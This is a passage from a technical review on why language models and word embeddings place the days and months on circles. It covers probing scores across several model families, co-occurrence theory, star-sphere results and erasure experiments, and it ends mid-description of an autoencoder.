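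On a unit circle, 1 January and the start of July are 2 apart, while 31 December and 1 January are at the same point. On a semicircle, the distance is d = 2 sin(πδ/2), so 1 January and 31 December are 2 apart. Comparing the two shapes is a way to test whether a model's representation of the year forms a closed loop.

Ordinary multi-dimensional scaling turns the distances into coordinates, and a regression finds the matrix W that brings the activations closest to those coordinates. This makes the method a linear probe whose targets come from the chosen shape. Its error on held-out examples is the stress:

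S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ², over all pairs i < j.

Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, where S is the stress, so a higher score means a better fit. A score of 2.5 corresponds to a stress of 0.08, or a typical error 29% as large as the typical distance.

A circle's score should be compared with a baseline of about 1, not zero. Points scattered at random in a plane and scaled to the best overall size have a stress of about 1 − 2/π, which gives a score of 1.0. When the researchers shuffled the labels, their circular fits scored between 0.8 and 1.0, so only scores well above 1 are evidence of a circle.

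The other five shapes are a straight line, a line and a semicircle with logarithmic spacing, a "discrete" circle that counts distance in steps around the loop, and clusters, in which any two different labels are equally far apart. The researchers gave every shape three dimensions, which can hold at most four equidistant points. Clusters can therefore fit the four seasons but not 365 dates, however the model represents them. This means the test compares the circle with lines and arcs, but not with the natural alternative, an equidistant arrangement.

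### Dates and clock times in eight models

Each prompt describes three people doing the same thing on different dates, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January". It ends with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was", which the model must complete with a name. Tiblias and colleagues used up to 500 correctly answered prompts per model and tried every shape at every layer.

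The tests covered Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B in two versions each: a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They also included instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose weights were stored at reduced precision to save computing power. The scores below come from five repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the map on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest.

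| Model | Dates: best shape | Score | Correct answers | Clock times: best shape | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, tuned | Circle | 2.91 | 93% | Circle | 1.48 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Circle | 2.48 | 39% | Circle | 1.30 | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | Circle | 2.50 | 81% | Circle | 1.28 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | Circle | 3.27 | 36% | Circle | 1.14 | 19% |
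| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | Circle | 2.97 | 38% | Semicircle | 1.26 | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | Discrete circle | 2.12 | 39% | Circle | 1.28 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | Circle | 2.80 | 21% | Circle | 1.29 | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | Circle | 3.14 | 31% | Circle | 1.51 | 18% |

A closed loop fits dates best in all eight models, but it fits some models better than others. The stress in the tuned 3B Llama is about twice that in the tuned Qwen. Stress reflects both uneven spacing and the scatter of individual prompts, so this difference does not show that Llama's circle is less regular.

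Model size has little effect on the fit between 3 and 8 billion parameters, though the circles fit somewhat better in the 70B model. Tiblias and colleagues describe the rings in tuned models as tighter than those in base models. The tuned versions of Llama and Qwen do score higher than their base versions, but Gemma's base version scores higher than its tuned one.

A model that guessed among the three names would be right a third of the time. Qwen and Gemma do about that well on dates, so many of their "correctly answered" prompts were probably lucky guesses. Yet their circles fit better than that of the 3B Llama, which is right 81% of the time, so a good circle evidently doesn't show that the model can answer the question.

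The method finds shapes other than circles for some other concepts, which makes the agreement on dates more informative. For durations and how often something happens, a line with logarithmic spacing fit best in all eight models. For events of the twentieth century, a semicircle fit best in all five tuned models. In a separate test with only four candidate shapes, a sphere fit the world's cities best in all three families.

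The agreement on clock times is much weaker evidence, as the shuffled labels suggested. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle in Qwen at the last token of the time itself, but no organised shape at the end of the prompt. They suggest that the two clock times in each prompt may interfere, since the question begins with a phrase such as "It is now 19:37".

### The circle's narrow lead

In cross-validation, the best shape for dates was often statistically tied with the second-, third- and fourth-best. Tiblias and colleagues therefore refitted every shape to 500 random resamples of the data for all models except the 70B one. The circle ranked first in all seven of these models, including the base Llama.

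| Model | Circle | Discrete circle | Semicircle | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 2.21 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 2.27 | 2.21 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | 2.86 | 2.35 | 2.74 | 2.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 2.61 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.71 | 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 2.52 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 2.81 | 2.19 | 2.74 | 2.35 |

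The differences are statistically clear but small. The semicircle, which places December and January as far apart as possible, has only 7% to 26% higher stress than the circle. More resampling makes each score more precise but doesn't widen the gap between the two scores.

A linear map can stretch a flat circle into an ellipse, but it cannot cut the loop open. If the dates lay evenly on a perfect flat circle with no scatter, the best regression onto the semicircle would produce an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, which scores about 2.1. Qwen and Gemma score between 2.4 and 2.7 on the semicircle, so their dates must spread into more dimensions than the plane of a circle. Those dimensions could hold a regular ripple on top of the circle, or the twelve months could be close to equidistant from one another, in which case a linear map could bend them into either a circle or a semicircle.

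In each of the families, a closed loop describes dates slightly better than an open arc does. This doesn't show that their circles have the same shape, and it isn't evidence about weekdays, because the prompts contain only days of the year. For weekdays, the best evidence across families is still the calendar order that Gupta and colleagues found in three models.

### The same dates under different questions

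Tiblias and colleagues also kept the three sentences about dates and changed only the ending. Completing "The only person that mowed the lawn in fall is" requires the season, and completing a similar ending about a "cold month" requires the temperature. The ending comes after the dates, so it cannot affect the activations there. Any change of shape has to appear later, and they looked for it at the end of the prompt.

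For the season question, clusters fit better than any other shape in all eight models. The scores ranged from 6.0 to 8.5, where a score of 7 means a typical error of 3% of the typical distance. A question about the time of day, such as who goes for a walk in the morning, gave the same result. The results were more consistent across families for these two questions than for the circle of dates.

For the season prompts, however, the label also changed from the day of the year to one of four seasons. If a model separates the dates into four groups whose centres do not lie in one plane, a linear map can send those groups to any four points, so nearly every shape fits. In the tuned 3B Llama, clusters scored 6.85 when resampled, the circle 6.52 and even the straight line 6.31. The results are good evidence that seasons are easy to tell apart at the end of the prompt, but weak evidence about how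 they are arranged.

The problem is worse for the temperature question, which has only two labels, warm and cold. In the tuned 3B Llama, every shape had exactly the same score except the circle, whose formula puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues call these scores unreliable and recommend simpler probes for features with two values.

A fairer comparison would also fit the day-of-year circle at the end of the season prompts. If the fit were much worse there than with the "who was first" question, clusters would have replaced the circle. Otherwise, the model may hold both, and the researchers raise the possibility that models keep several valid arrangements at once.

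### Do the irregularities agree?

Finding a perfect circle in two models is weak evidence of a common cause, because models could learn one for many unrelated reasons. A circle is the simplest arrangement that keeps the months in order and gives each an equivalent position. Text statistics that depend only on the distance between months lead to a circle, and so does the need to do modular addition.

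A specific flaw shared by several models is harder to explain as a coincidence. Suppose one model's widest gap is between Friday and Saturday. If another model's irregularities were unrelated, its widest gap would fall in the same place one time in seven. The chance of three models agreeing would be 1 in 49, and the chance of two models ranking all seven gaps in the same order would be 1 in 5,040. Modular addition doesn't explain uneven gaps, because adding one day is the same calculation wherever it starts. Training text could explain them, since people write about weekends differently from working days. Shared flaws would therefore be evidence that the circles match because the models learned from similar text, rather than because they use the circles for modular addition.

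The gaps between days have not yet been compared across model families. Gupta and colleagues report gaps of 44° to 60° in Llama-3.1-8B but give no corresponding figures for Mistral 7B or GPT-2 XL. All three models are openly available, so measuring the gaps would take little effort.

The circle of months is not flat but has a regular ripple. Karkada and colleagues plotted the months in three dimensions and found that the circle rises and falls twice per year, forming a saddle. Modell and colleagues had earlier seen a similar ripple in Mistral 7B. But the ripple has the same regular pattern across all the months, and Karkada and colleagues derive it from the same symmetric word statistics as the circle. Finding it in two models is therefore weaker evidence of a close match than finding the same month out of place in both. The ripple's size relative to the circle would be a better test, since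 two models could easily differ in it, but no one appears to have compared it across families.

"May" is the best example of a month out of place. In word embeddings trained on lower-case Wikipedia text, the month shares one vector with the verb "may", which moves it off the circle. Karkada and colleagues therefore leave it out when they compute the principal components.

The same researchers found that "May" was off the circle in every layer of Gemma 2 2B when they gave the model the month's name alone. When they wrote "The month of the year is May" instead, the distortion faded from layer to layer. Gemma's vocabulary distinguishes "May" from "may", so lower-casing cannot be the cause, but the capitalised word has other uses, such as at the start of a question or as a surname.

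A word embedding and a language model both misplace "May", which is also a common verb in text. This shared flaw is more specific evidence for the text explanation than the circle itself, although it comes from plots and only one language model. The next step is to give Llama, Qwen and Mistral the month names without context. If "May" is out of place in all three and returns to the circle when context is added, their similarity goes beyond the circular shape.

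Historical years form an open curve instead of a circle, but it has a similar flaw. In the word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues found kinks at the years of the two world wars. They attribute these to the many Wikipedia articles about the wars, which make those years co-occur unusually with other years. A kink at 1914 or 1939 in several model families would be hard to explain by any calculation that models do with years.

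### Similarity across the whole vocabulary

Calendar circles are a small part of a larger debate about whether neural networks converge on the same representations. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world despite differences in architecture, training data and modality (such as text or images). Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that the token embeddings of different language models share much of their geometry. Tiblias and colleagues present their results as further support for Huh's hypothesis.

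Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that representations align but notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models on only one measure, the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found that mainly the agreement about near neighbours remained after their shuffling test. They found no such agreement between modalities about how far apart those neighbours are. They call their narrower claim, that models converge on shared neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

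The evidence for calendar circles also mostly concerns which days or months are neighbours, not how far apart they are. Gröger's result is a reason not to assume that the distances match too. That result did not come from data on weekdays or months, though, and their regular statistics might produce closer agreement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the measures behind this contrast differ both in whether they look at near neighbours or the whole set of points and in whether they compare relations or distances. The paper therefore measures relations and distances at both scales. A study of calendar circles could likewise score order and spacing separately, first for adjacent days and then for all 21 pairs of days.

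*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious, because larger models offer more possible correlations between their activations and any given property. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to cover how models use a representation. Spurious agreement is less of a concern for calendar circles than for whole vocabularies, because researchers can check the order of the days against a known answer and change the activations to see whether the output changes to match.

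*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on several language models and compared the resulting features by topic, such as emotions. The same approach could isolate the features for days or months in each model, which might allow a direct comparison of the circles.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared ways of mapping representations between models trained separately, each on a single language. On all 36 language pairs, a rotation found the matching item more often than a more flexible linear map, by 11 percentage points on average, even though the linear map always had the smaller squared error. This favours Procrustes alignment, which fits a rotation, for comparing circles across models.

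### Three families, overlapping text

The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma all draw heavily on the public web, so their training sets overlap, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. Agreement between the families is therefore closer to one observation than to three independent ones, and agreement between sizes and versions within a family adds even less evidence.

Removing the duplicate pages would not make the families independent. Prieto and colleagues found that month names in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, have cyclic correlations. Applying PCA to the record of which months appear in each passage gives a circle without any neural network. They repeated their main results on OpenWebText, a different collection of web pages. Two companies could train on entirely different documents and still learn from almost the same calendar statistics, because the people who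 wrote those documents live by the same calendar.

Tiblias and colleagues note a related bias in their study. The models learned mostly from English text, and the prompts assume the Gregorian calendar and a northern climate in which December is cold. The agreement between models may not extend to text from places where the seasons are reversed or people use another calendar.

Because of this dependence, agreement between families does not prove that the circle is the best or only way to represent a cycle, though the dependence does not count against the text explanation. Comparing models trained on different single languages would reduce the overlap in training data. An English model and a French one share few sentences, but both learn from text by people who use the same twelve months. If their circles matched, shared documents could not be the reason. The month of May would be a useful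 check. Without context, "May" should be out of place in the English model's circle because the word is also a verb. The French "mai" is not a verb, so it should not be out of place for that reason.

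## How can word co-occurrence alone produce a circle?

Karkada and colleagues prove that a word embedding with enough dimensions will place the months on circles if the rate at which two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. To prove this, they turn counts of word pairs into a matrix, find its eigenvectors and read each month's coordinates off them.

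### From word counts to a matrix

Karkada and colleagues counted words in the November 2023 English Wikipedia, after converting the text to lower case and removing the shortest articles. They kept the 25,000 most frequent words, which left 2.72 billion tokens. They paired words that were at most 16 places apart and gave closer pairs more weight, from 16 for direct neighbours down to 1 for words 16 places apart.

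Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair drawn from these counts consists of words i and j, and Pᵢ the probability of word i. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would be close to PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures how far the text departs from that:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, positive when they appear together more often than that, and negative when less often. Every entry lies between −2 and 2.

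M is nearly the same as an older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ). A pair that appears together at twice the chance rate has an M of 0.67 and a PMI of 0.69. The two measures differ more for strongly linked words, and at ten times the chance rate they are 1.64 and 2.30. M is easier to work with because it is bounded. A pair that never appears together has a PMI of minus infinity, which makes a least-squares fit impossible without a correction.

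### What training keeps

Researchers knew that short vectors can summarise these counts long before anyone discovered the calendar circles. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) describes the finding that the inner products of vectors of about 300 numbers closely reproduce the PMI of a whole vocabulary, and notes that nobody seemed to have a theoretical explanation.

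Word2vec training moves the vectors of words that appear together towards each other and pushes unrelated words apart. Karkada and other co-authors showed in 2025 that this is approximately the same as choosing vectors that minimise

‖WWᵀ − M‖²,

where W has one row per word. WWᵀ is the Gram matrix of the whole vocabulary, so training tries to make the inner product of any two word vectors equal to their entry in M.

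An embedding with only a few hundred numbers for each of 25,000 words cannot match every entry of M. The closest match comes from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector here is a list of 25,000 numbers, one per word, that multiplying by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. M is a sum of patterns, one for each eigenvector, and the eigenvalue sets the strength of each pattern. An embedding with d dimensions can keep d patterns, and the error is smallest when it keeps those with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each dimension is its number in the corresponding eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

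Adding dimensions therefore adds finer and weaker patterns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same result to words that form a tree of categories instead of a cycle.

If the embedding has enough dimensions for every pattern and M has no negative eigenvalues, the Gram matrix equals M exactly. (For real text, M does have negative eigenvalues, as discussed below.) The inner products among the months are then the months' 12 × 12 block of M, and the other 24,988 words have no further effect on the months' shape.

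### Why the eigenvectors are sines and cosines

Translation symmetry is an assumption about that block. In full, it requires that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × (a function of the distance between i and j),

with December and January one month apart. Some months can be more common than others, because PᵢPⱼ already allows for that. The excess over chance has to be the same for January and February as for June and July.

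Under this assumption, each row of the block is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. This makes the block a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors are always sines and cosines. The explanation is short and easiest to follow with the seven days.

Write C(r) for the entry between two days r steps apart, and call it their similarity. Give day d the value cos θd. Multiplying the matrix by this wave gives day d the new value

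Σ C(r) cos θ(d + r), with r running from −3 to 3.

The day r steps ahead and the day r steps behind have the same similarity, and their cosines add up to 2 cos θr · cos θd. The sum is therefore cos θd multiplied by

λ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos θ + 2C(2) cos 2θ + 2C(3) cos 3θ.

This factor is the same for every day, so the wave keeps its shape and is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The wave must also join up between Sunday and Monday, so it has to complete a whole number k of turns per week, which gives θ = 2πk/7. The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue.

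That equality is what makes the shape round. The cosine supplies one coordinate and the sine another, both with the same strength, so day d lies at

√(2λ/7) · (cos 2πkd/7, sin 2πkd/7).

For k = 0, the wave is constant across the days, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. Each other value of k is one harmonic with its own plane, and k = 1 is the simple circle. The twelve months work the same way, except that their sixth harmonic alternates between two values and has no sine partner.

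### A week worked out by hand

As an invented example, suppose a day has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. Monday's row of the matrix is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, and Tuesday's is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2.

The constant wave has eigenvalue 2.60, the sum of a row. For one turn per week, the formula gives

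1 + 2(0.5 × 0.623 − 0.2 × 0.223 − 0.1 × 0.901) = 1.354.

| Turns per week | Eigenvalue (occurs twice) | Radius | Share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.354 | 0.62 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.542 | 0.39 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.29 | 14% |

The first two principal components show a regular heptagon of radius 0.62, with the days in calendar order. To produce this shape, it is enough that similarity falls with the distance between days and that Sunday counts as next to Monday. The other 38% of the variance lies outside this plane, where the seven points, followed in calendar order, go around two and three times.

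Symmetry alone guarantees circles but not calendar order. If two of the similarities are swapped, so that neighbouring days have 0.2 and days two steps apart have 0.5, the matrix is still circulant. However, the largest eigenvalue after that of the constant vector is now 1.219, and it belongs to the pattern that makes three turns per week. The days still form a regular heptagon in the top plane, but their order around it is Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. The original example produces calendar order because similarity falls steadily as days get further apart.

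### The exponential case

Karkada and colleagues find that similarity between months falls off roughly exponentially, so each extra month multiplies it by about the same factor q. They also count the long way round, since a mention of April and January may refer to the January before or the one after. For n points on the cycle, the eigenvalue of harmonic k is then

λₖ = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πk/n) + q²).

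When the points are dense, as with the days of the year, the radius of harmonic k approaches

aₖ = √(2σ / (1 + π²σ²k²)).

Here σ is the distance over which similarity falls to 37% of its starting value, in units where the whole cycle has length 2. σ alone determines the relative sizes of all the harmonics, and therefore the whole shape except for its scale.

The radius shrinks as k grows, so the plain circle, which is the first harmonic, always has the largest radius. However slowly similarity falls, the formula limits this circle's share of the variance to about 66% for seven days, 63% for twelve months and 61% for dense points. The rest forms the ripple on top of the circle. This limit gives a way to distinguish the two explanations of the circles. If the average weekday activations in a language model had 90% of their variance in the first harmonic, the ring would be flatter than exponential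 co-occurrence allows, and something else, perhaps a calculation, would have to explain the difference.

The same exponential rule predicts an open curve for historical years, because the sequence has a first and a last year. Its waves do not have to join up at the ends, so they complete fractional numbers of turns.

### How well does it fit the months?

Karkada and colleagues first checked the symmetry. They plotted the average similarity at each distance, with bars showing the variation among months. The exponential curve follows these averages closely except at distance zero, where each month is compared with itself. An error there adds the same constant to every eigenvalue. This changes the harmonics' proportions, although, as they point out, it cannot change their order. In the worked example, raising a day's similarity with itself from 1 to 1.5 cuts the plain circle's share from 62%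 to 50%.

They then estimated σ from the Wikipedia counts and drew the predicted curve and Gram matrix next to those of the Wikipedia embeddings and of Gemma 2 2B. All three look alike, but the paper gives no score for how closely they match for the months. In another figure, they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word and plotted pairs of components for all 365 dates. These plots show the looping curves that two waves of different frequencies should trace.

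Karkada and colleagues computed the Wikipedia embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M, without running word2vec, so the agreement with those embeddings is less surprising than it looks. The comparison tests only whether real month counts are close enough to symmetrical. The claim about training rests on the 2025 result.

Gemma provides a harder test, because its training never refers to M. The researchers used the prompt that gives each month's name some context, and they still derived the predicted shape from Wikipedia, although Gemma also learned from other text. A model with 26 layers and a different training objective could easily have arranged the months differently, so the resemblance is some evidence for the prediction, though it would be stronger if the researchers had measured how close the match is.

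*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* measures the embeddings using a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The distance between two months alone accounts for 87% of the variation in their similarity. Across the first four components, the mean cosine between the months' actual and predicted positions is 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months are shuffled. The median step between months is 31° in the first plane and 66° in the second, while the theory predicts 30° and 60°.

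The first two eigenvalues should be equal, but they differ enough to make the ring an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide. The paper takes its predicted similarities from the same counts that produce the embeddings, so the 0.96 again measures how symmetrical the text is. That score falls to 0.90 if the verb "may" is not filtered out.

The pattern does not seem to depend on how one counts co-occurrences. Prieto and colleagues found cyclic correlations using a much wider window than 16 words, recording only which words appear somewhere in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

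### Do weekends break the symmetry?

All of these counts are for months. No published test of the symmetry appears to cover weekdays, even though weekdays have the best-documented circles in language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* mentions weekdays in its abstract but tests months, musical chords and stars.

One would expect the days of the week to fit the theory poorly, because "Saturday" and "Sunday" may well appear together more often than other neighbouring days do. They share opening hours, sports fixtures and the word "weekend". It doesn't matter if writers mention Friday more often than Tuesday, since the theory allows for differences in frequency.

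If the similarity of Saturday and Sunday in the worked example rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the two leading eigenvalues are no longer equal (they become 1.45 and 1.34). The gap between Saturday and Sunday in the top plane shrinks from 51° to 40°, while the gaps from Friday to Saturday and from Sunday to Monday each widen to 61°. The remaining gaps are 47° or 51°.

That is slightly more uneven than the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, where Gupta and colleagues measured gaps between 44° and 60°. A modest weekend effect in the text would therefore be enough to explain the unevenness, though the range alone does not show that the weekend is responsible. If the text explanation is right, gaps computed from the seven similarities in a large body of text should be narrow and wide between the same days as the model's gaps.

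### Where the proof stops

The theorem is about word embeddings. The evidence that it extends to language models is the resemblance in the figures and earlier findings, cited by Karkada and colleagues, that language models learn simple pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. The theory also does not explain how context moves "May" back towards the circle in Gemma.

Even for word embeddings, the convenient version of the proof assumes that M is positive semi-definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. When computed from Wikipedia text, M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A matrix of inner products between vectors (a Gram matrix) cannot have negative eigenvalues, so no set of vectors has M as its Gram matrix.

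Karkada and colleagues solve this problem by noting that word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. The context vectors can include the minus signs from M's negative eigenvalues. The Gram matrix of the word vectors then equals |M|, which has the same eigenvectors as M but with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value. If the positive and negative parts of M are each symmetrical, |M| is too, and the word vectors still form a circle. Their plots of the month counts show this symmetry in both parts.

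When word and context vectors are separate, any invertible linear map of the word vectors leaves the fit to M unchanged if the context vectors change to compensate. Such a map could flatten a circle into a thin ellipse. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by assuming that training starts with the two sets of vectors as rotated copies of each other.

The other drawback is that the theory typically misses the absolute size of the harmonics, although their relative sizes, which are what matter for comparing the shapes of circles, look right. The researchers attribute this to using M instead of |M| for their predictions. They used M because it is simpler. Finding the similarities in M requires only the counts for the months, while finding those in |M| requires the eigenvectors for the whole vocabulary.

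The evidence from language models is also thin. For calendar months, Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with only one language model, Gemma 2 2B. Their second model, EmbeddingGemma, comes from the same developer, and they used it only for the map of US states. A match in one model cannot show that text statistics explain the agreement among Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

### Musical chords and stars

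*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. A group is a collection of operations, such as moving every month forward by one, that can be combined and undone. The paper proves that whenever a group's operations leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the group determines which patterns can appear in the embedding. The text determines only how strong each pattern is. For a cycle, the patterns are sines and cosines.

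Its musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords. One operation moves every chord up a semitone, and another swaps major with minor and reverses the direction. In 371 Bach chorales, the similarities between chords have 300 free values. Symmetry under these operations reduces them to 19, which still account for 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that percentage.

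The top plane shows the circle of fifths, the music-theory diagram in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. This is the musical version of the week with swapped similarities. Bach's harmony links chords a fifth apart more closely than chords a semitone apart, so the strongest harmonic goes round five times per octave. Each semitone is then a turn of 150°, and seven semitones end 30° short of three full turns, which puts chords a fifth apart next to each other. The mean cosine between predicted and actual positions is 0.98.

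The paper finds the same circle in ChordBERT, a small network with 4.7 million parameters trained on sequences of chords. The cosine is 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. The researchers measured it in the third layer, which they chose because the pattern was strong there, and they estimated the similarities from ChordBERT's own activations. The score therefore shows that the network has the symmetry, but not that its proportions match those in Bach.

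The test on large language models uses objects in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported earlier in 2026 that models asked about the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects represent them on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts that the first three components should give the sphere, the next five a finer set of waves over its surface, and the next seven an even finer set. These waves, called spherical harmonics, are the counterpart of the harmonics on a circle.

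The paper reanalysed the released activations of seven models. For each model, the table shows how much of the variation in the Gram matrix is explained by the angle between objects, and whether the waves appear in order from coarse to fine.

| Model | Explained by angle | Predicted order of waves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | Yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | Yes |
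| Qwen3-32B | 44% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 24% | Borderline |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7% | No |

This comparison is broader than any for the calendar, covering models from five developers with up to 235 billion parameters. The finer waves are good evidence for the theory because it predicted them, while the original study had described only a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, the best match to the second set has a mean cosine of 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects.

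The connection to text is weaker for positions in the sky. In the general Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence has almost no correlation with position (0.01), partly because names such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually mean something else. The researchers therefore searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also appeared together in the text. These star guides, which contain only 131,000 words, give a rough sphere, with a cosine of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the 0.92 found in Mistral Large 2.

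But the researchers picked the books because they have the property the theory needs. The result shows that such text exists and that a large model's training data could have included enough of it. The models may also have learned the positions from tables of coordinates, which would produce the same sphere without word co-occurrence.

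## Does the circle survive when the text statistics or the network's size change?

Karkada and colleagues erased the information about which months often appear near each other, such as January and February, and the months still formed a circle in calendar order. If that information were the reason for the circle, erasing it ought to have destroyed the circle.

### Erasing the months' co-occurrence with each other

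They started from the co-occurrence matrix M for 25,000 words of Wikipedia and set every pair of months to the chance rate, Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ. This turns all 144 entries in the months' 12 × 12 block into zeros and leaves the other 625 million or so alone. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the edited matrix. The Gram matrix of the months came out close to the original month counts, the very numbers they had deleted. (As before, they left "May" out of the PCA.)

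This result depends on limiting the embedding to 1,000 dimensions, which keeps only the strongest 4% of the patterns in M. A small block of zeros has little effect on those patterns, so the rest of the vocabulary determines where the months end up. With 25,000 dimensions, the word and context vectors could reproduce the edited matrix exactly, including the zeros.

The paper's abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers edited the matrix rather than the text. Deleting the sentences would also have changed other counts, such as how often "December" appears near "snow". They also did not retrain a language model, so the result applies only to word embeddings.

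The order of the months comes from how often they appear with other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". Two months that appear with similar words get similar vectors, even if they never appear together. To test this, Karkada and colleagues cut the vocabulary down to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the block for pairs of months still set to zero. The circle reappeared, this time with "May" included in the PCA. When they replaced the ten seasonal words with the seventeen number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order.

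The seasonal words were chosen by ranking the vocabulary on how strongly each word's links to the months rise and fall once per year. That ranking uses the calendar, so the test shows that a few well-chosen words are enough, but not that such words are typical. A further test partly addresses this by drawing helper words at random from the whole vocabulary. Adding more of them also reduced the error in the months' positions, though more slowly than adding seasonal words did. Many ordinary words therefore seem to carry weak traces of the season.

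### The hidden time of year

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Every passage has an unstated time of year t, and each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ. The chance of meeting the word at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is positive near the peak, negative far from it, and zero on average. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

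P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)).

K(Δ), the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year, depends only on how far apart the two peaks are. This is the translation symmetry that the earlier proof required as an assumption.

In an invented example, every seasonal word is 80% more common than average at its peak and 80% less common half a year later, following a cosine in between. K(Δ) is then 0.32 times the cosine of the seasonal gap. Two words with the same peak appear together at 1.32 times the chance rate, words whose peaks are three months apart at the chance rate, and words whose peaks are six months apart at 0.68 times that rate.

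Suppose 1,000 such words, including the twelve months, have peaks spread evenly over the year. With K as the entries of the matrix, the pattern that completes one turn per year has an eigenvalue of 160, and the months' own block accounts for only 1.9 of that. Setting the block to zero moves the months about 1% closer to the centre of the circle and doesn't change their angles.

More generally, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects 144 entries. A standard theorem limits how far eigenvectors can turn to roughly the size of the change divided by the gap, so with enough seasonal words they barely turn. Because real text has many patterns besides the season, the researchers also added yes-or-no attributes, such as gender or plural, to the model. The circle remained, provided that these attributes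 and the season affect co-occurrence independently.

This makes the text explanation broader than "months appear near neighbouring months", and harder to test. Removing every sentence that mentions two months from a language model's training data would probably leave its circle in place, and that result would be weak evidence against the text explanation.

The circle of weekdays may be more fragile than the circle of months. The season affects what people wear, eat, plant and play, but far fewer words depend on whether it is Tuesday or Thursday, so the weekday circle may rely more on the days' direct co-occurrence with each other. Running the same deletion on weekdays would be easy, but nobody appears to have published it.

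### Packing 10,000 words into a narrow layer

The small networks of Prieto and colleagues get their circle from text in a different way. They train on 1.6 million samples, each covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records whether each of the 10,000 most common words, excluding words like "the" and "of", appears in that text. This format is called a "bag of words" because it discards word order and counts.

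The network, an autoencoder, multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get m numbers, with m much smaller than 10,000, and rebuilds the list as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

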